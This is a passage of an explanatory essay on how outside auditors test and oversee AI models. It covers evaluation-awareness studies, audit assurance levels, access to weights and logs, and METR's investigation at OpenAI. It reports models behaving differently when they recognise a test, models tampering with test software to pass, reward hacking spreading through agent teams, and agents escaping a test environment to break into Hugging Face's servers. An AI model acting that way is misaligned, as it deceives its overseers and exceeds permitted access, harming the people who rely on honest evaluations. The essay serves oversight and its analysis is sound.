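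Some experiments suggest that recognizing a test can have a large effect on a model's behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. To check whether such remarks caused the difference, the researchers inserted them into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 remarks shifted compliance in the predicted direction. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either more dangerous or safer, depending on the purpose stated in its reasoning.

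A model can also behave differently in tests when its reasoning contains no detected mention of testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams deliberately trained models to use type hints, a harmless feature of Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7 points in one model and 65 in another. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result does not show that ordinary training produces such a difference.

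*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a smaller effect. Earlier experiments may have overstated how much models behave well because they suspect a test. Those experiments suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition and found that models then refused fewer harmful requests, but they may have partly suppressed refusal itself. The 2026 study located 5,000 neurons in QwQ-32B, another open model, whose activity changed most when the model wrote about being in a test, and held them at their usual level. The remarks almost disappeared and refusals fell, even in answers that would not have contained such a remark. The loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. Recognizing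 a test without mentioning it could still explain some of the rest, and the breakdown covers one model's refusals, not sabotage or cheating by agents.

In *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI researchers varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, looking for actions that the people in charge would not approve. The largest effects came from instructions and from conflicts between the model's goal and its users' goals. The researchers also varied the label that models used for their reasoning, and included one label that is common in published safety tests. Changing the label affected the behaviour of the most capable models only slightly. This is some evidence that small test-like cues do not greatly change these models' behaviour, but if the rest of the scenario already looked like a test, changing the label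 would not have made much difference.

Auditors can't yet give a single figure for how much the setting changes a failure rate, and a small effect on refusals does not rule out a large one on sabotage. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models, but two of them could distinguish the tests from real use when asked. How far this result applies to real use depends on how much those two models change their behavior when they recognize a test.

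### Narrowing the gap

Auditors can build tests from real use, for example by taking real conversations and having the new model write the next reply. This gives realistic prompts in realistic proportions, but it does not remove every clue that the model is being tested. When Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the identity of the original model still explained 8–11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. Agents are harder to test this way because an auditor can't let one send real emails or delete real files and has to simulate the results. Past conversations also contain few examples of new uses, such as a team of agents that no customer has yet set up.

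Monitoring after release avoids most of these problems because the users, tools and teammates are real. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards at this stage for that reason. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, and a cheat that takes 27 minutes to spread through a team can do so before anyone reads a daily report. The monitor's miss rate is also harder to measure in real use because nobody has planted known failures.

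A developer can also state which tools and instructions the tests covered, how many agents worked together, and whether they could see one another's work. An auditor can then see that a result for single agents does not cover a team, and can pick test conditions from the customer's setting, as in the robust adversarial testing proposed for DNA software. It is hard to know what to list, because so many factors could matter. The 12 features in *Propensity Inference* alone allow about 7.4 million combinations. The paper sampled combinations at random and estimated each feature's separate effect, which works well unless a failure needs two features together. Developers can also overlook a factor entirely, and few would have thought to list the presence of a sentence explaining how a check accepts code.

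Any change of model, tools or instructions is a reason to test again. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave models ten examples of a teammate's code, many of which passed by tampering with the test software. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated this way in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The results for Opus 4.7 would have been a poor guide to Opus 5. The ranking of companies was roughly the reverse of Vaid's, where Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and the OpenAI models often did. The two studies tested different versions and different cheats, so neither establishes which company's models are safer in general.

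Retesting takes many runs if failures are rare. An auditor needs about 2,300 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Reusing the old scenarios makes the comparison fairer, but a newer model may have learned to recognise them. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a change. In Vaid's teams, one new entry in the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96%, even though the model, tools and instructions stayed the same. An auditor can't retest after every change to a record that changes every round, so the original test has to include records with accepted cheats.

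## What outside auditors of AI companies are allowed to see

Most of the checks described so far require something only the developer can supply, such as the seed, the weights or complete transcripts. An AI auditor usually sees only what the developer agrees to show, whereas in the DNA cases a judge could order a company to hand over its code.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for changing this. It defines an audit as outside experts using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. By that definition, even a thorough test of a chatbot through its public website is not an audit.

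Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which helps fund AVERI. According to The Decoder, AVERI has also received donations from employees of leading AI companies. The authors know the work well, but several of their employers would gain from more demand for audits.

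### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model over the internet, with its reasoning, token scores and switchable filters; a few internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company hid; differences between its documents and its practice |
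| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | The company's own tests gave the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; all weights, training data and computing records, with authority to examine anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring; collusion between several parties |
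| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

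The proposal covers whole companies because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a company may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to list the model version and safeguards it depends on, and to lapse if the company changes either.

A higher level makes the evidence more trustworthy but doesn't increase the amount of it. An AAL-4 auditor who ran only 30 independent scenarios would get the same zero-failure bound as anyone else who ran 30. The AAL-1 example has a similar weakness, because an auditor could find "no evidence" after ten attempts or ten thousand. The levels also allow the kind of lenient reading that weakened ASB 018. For example, an AAL-2 auditor receives "samples" of logs, with no minimum number. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there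 are no agreed criteria yet that are detailed enough for these audits.

### What corresponds to the source code

The items that defendants requested in the DNA cases have rough equivalents for a language model:

| DNA software | Language model | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A description of the model's design, training and sampling | Judge the method and plan tests |
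| Executable program | Use of the model, with control over its settings | Measure failure rates |
| Source code | The training and serving code, and the weights | Look for coding faults; run the model independently |
| Change log | A history of model versions, instructions, filters and tools | Decide whether old test results still apply |
| Validation data | Test prompts, complete transcripts and grades | Recount the failures and the trials |

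The defence in *Anderson* received some version of everything except the source code, which is more than most AI evaluators get. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access at the end of 2025.

The equivalence is weakest for source code. People wrote every rule in New York's DNA program, so Adams could read the code and find the rule that dropped loci. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which nobody wrote. A small model has 8 billion of them. Reading them at one per second would take about 250 years, and none of them is an instruction to cheat when a teammate has cheated. Researchers can look for patterns in the model's internal activity as it runs, but these are indirect evidence.

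Ordinary code still matters in an audit. Kimi K2 was unable to call tools because the software around the model omitted a marker, an error that an engineer could find by reading the code.

Access to a model's weights is more useful for running experiments than for inspecting the weights themselves. An auditor who has the weights can choose the seed and temperature, train the model further to see whether it stops refusing requests, and keep the test prompts hidden from the developer.

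### What logs, records and unfiltered outputs add

Some of these experiments need only broader query access to the model on the developer's servers. An auditor that can set the temperature and repeat prompts without limit can test the settings customers use and find out whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts. With token probabilities, it can also use Jones and colleagues' single-pass shortcut for rare failures.

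Unfiltered outputs show what happens if a safeguard fails. Suppose a model answers 1% of dangerous requests harmfully, and a separate filter blocks 99% of those answers. Customers then receive a harmful answer to one dangerous request in 10,000. An auditor who sends 1,000 such requests through the filter has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. With the filter off, the same requests would produce about ten. The auditor needs both results, because anyone who gets around the filter would receive harmful answers a hundred times as often as customers normally do.

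Training records can show whether the developer trained the model on the auditor's test prompts and whether training penalised the model's written reasoning, as in the run where Google saw silent reward hacks become more common. An auditor who knew of such a penalty would have good reason to trust the reasoning less. Logs of test runs, if complete, show how many attempts the developer made before the one it reported. The auditor gets technical means of detecting missing entries only at the top two levels.

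### Why developers limit access

AI developers have a stronger security argument for limiting auditors' access than the makers of DNA software did. A competitor could profit from TrueAllele's code, but someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen. Training data and logs may contain personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may bar some foreign nationals from seeing technical details. Companies that share an auditor may also worry that it will pass one company's ideas to another.

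These are good reasons to restrict who can copy weights or read customers' conversations, but not to withhold the number of scenarios and runs behind a published safety result, since those numbers would be of little help to a thief or a competitor.

Brundage and colleagues borrow several arrangements from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. The company can divide sensitive material among auditors so that few of them see all of it. A secure enclave, the kind of protected processor that IMMACULATE uses, could let auditors test a model without copying its weights or revealing their tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use.

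The company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could use what it sees to train its model to pass them. Supervised access can also be too restrictive to be useful, as the defence argued in *Pickett* about an inspection that allowed only handwritten notes.

When auditors get private access, however good, the public must trust the auditor instead of the company. NIST's reviewers declined to inspect laboratories' unpublished data for this reason. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, publishing a shorter version, and setting up a body to inspect the auditors' work. Someone other than the company and its auditor could then recheck the results, although the public still could not.

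### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with complete access may still be reluctant to publish bad news about a client. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that other team members disclose any they own, and that people wait for a period before moving between the auditing firm and the company. They also propose that auditing firms keep audits separate from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client.

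Other professions often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Under a 10% limit, an auditing firm would need at least ten clients. Few companies develop leading models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit unless auditors also find work elsewhere.

They would also forbid payment that depends on the result, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still fear losing future work or access. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on new ways to pay auditors. Even if someone else pays, though, the auditor still depends on the company if it controls future access.

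### METR's investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. For a later assessment in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their most capable models and to internal information, according to PulseAugur's *METR*. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not ones able to withstand serious security measures.

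In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But the report also notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from July 7 to 13. Investigating one week gives little information about how often agents behave this way.

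Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

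Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time, and that the investigation needed close contact to build trust.

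The other two described different circumstances. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

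Later in October, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which relayed the report, OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said the use of the app was not the only reason for the dismissals.

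Outsiders can't determine which account is right, because OpenAI has not publicly described the conduct or the information at issue. The dispute does show how much METR depended on the company it was investigating. OpenAI employed METR's main technical contact, decided which channels employees could use, and could dismiss that contact without publicly explaining why. If the two sides had agreed on written rules for communication beforehand, it would at least be easier to judge whether anyone had broken them.

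METR still depended on OpenAI after its tests ended. In a separate three-week pilot that summer, METR and Redwood found vulnerabilities in an earlier version of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI told METR it had fixed the ones affecting the live system, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

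Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce has a shorter assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

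- Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw reasoning, many transcripts and some safety documents.
- OpenAI approves the staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace.
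- OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information from the report, and Transluce can disclose if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

These terms go beyond AAL-1 in some respects, since Transluce works on site and sees internal transcripts. But six weeks is shorter than an AAL-2 audit, and the work covers one set of tests rather than the whole company. The right to report refusals is valuable because it lets readers see where evidence is missing. The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is the most serious limit, since those may be the company's most capable models and the public has no other way to examine them.

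OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the pilot because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. We cannot infer from the narrower access that the dismissals caused it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027.

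OpenAI has also tried to influence how assessors publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include giving it time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes more sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit than for a measured failure rate, which customers may need to decide whether to use the model.

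### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, 2026). This access is narrower than the audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which also examines the company's records and decisions, though some people read the Code as implying a need for independent auditors.

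American state law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. At the start of December 2026 it was only a discussion draft in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). These evaluators would not depend on the company for payment or future contracts. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts to do the main auditing work, and would rather have private auditors do it under public supervision.
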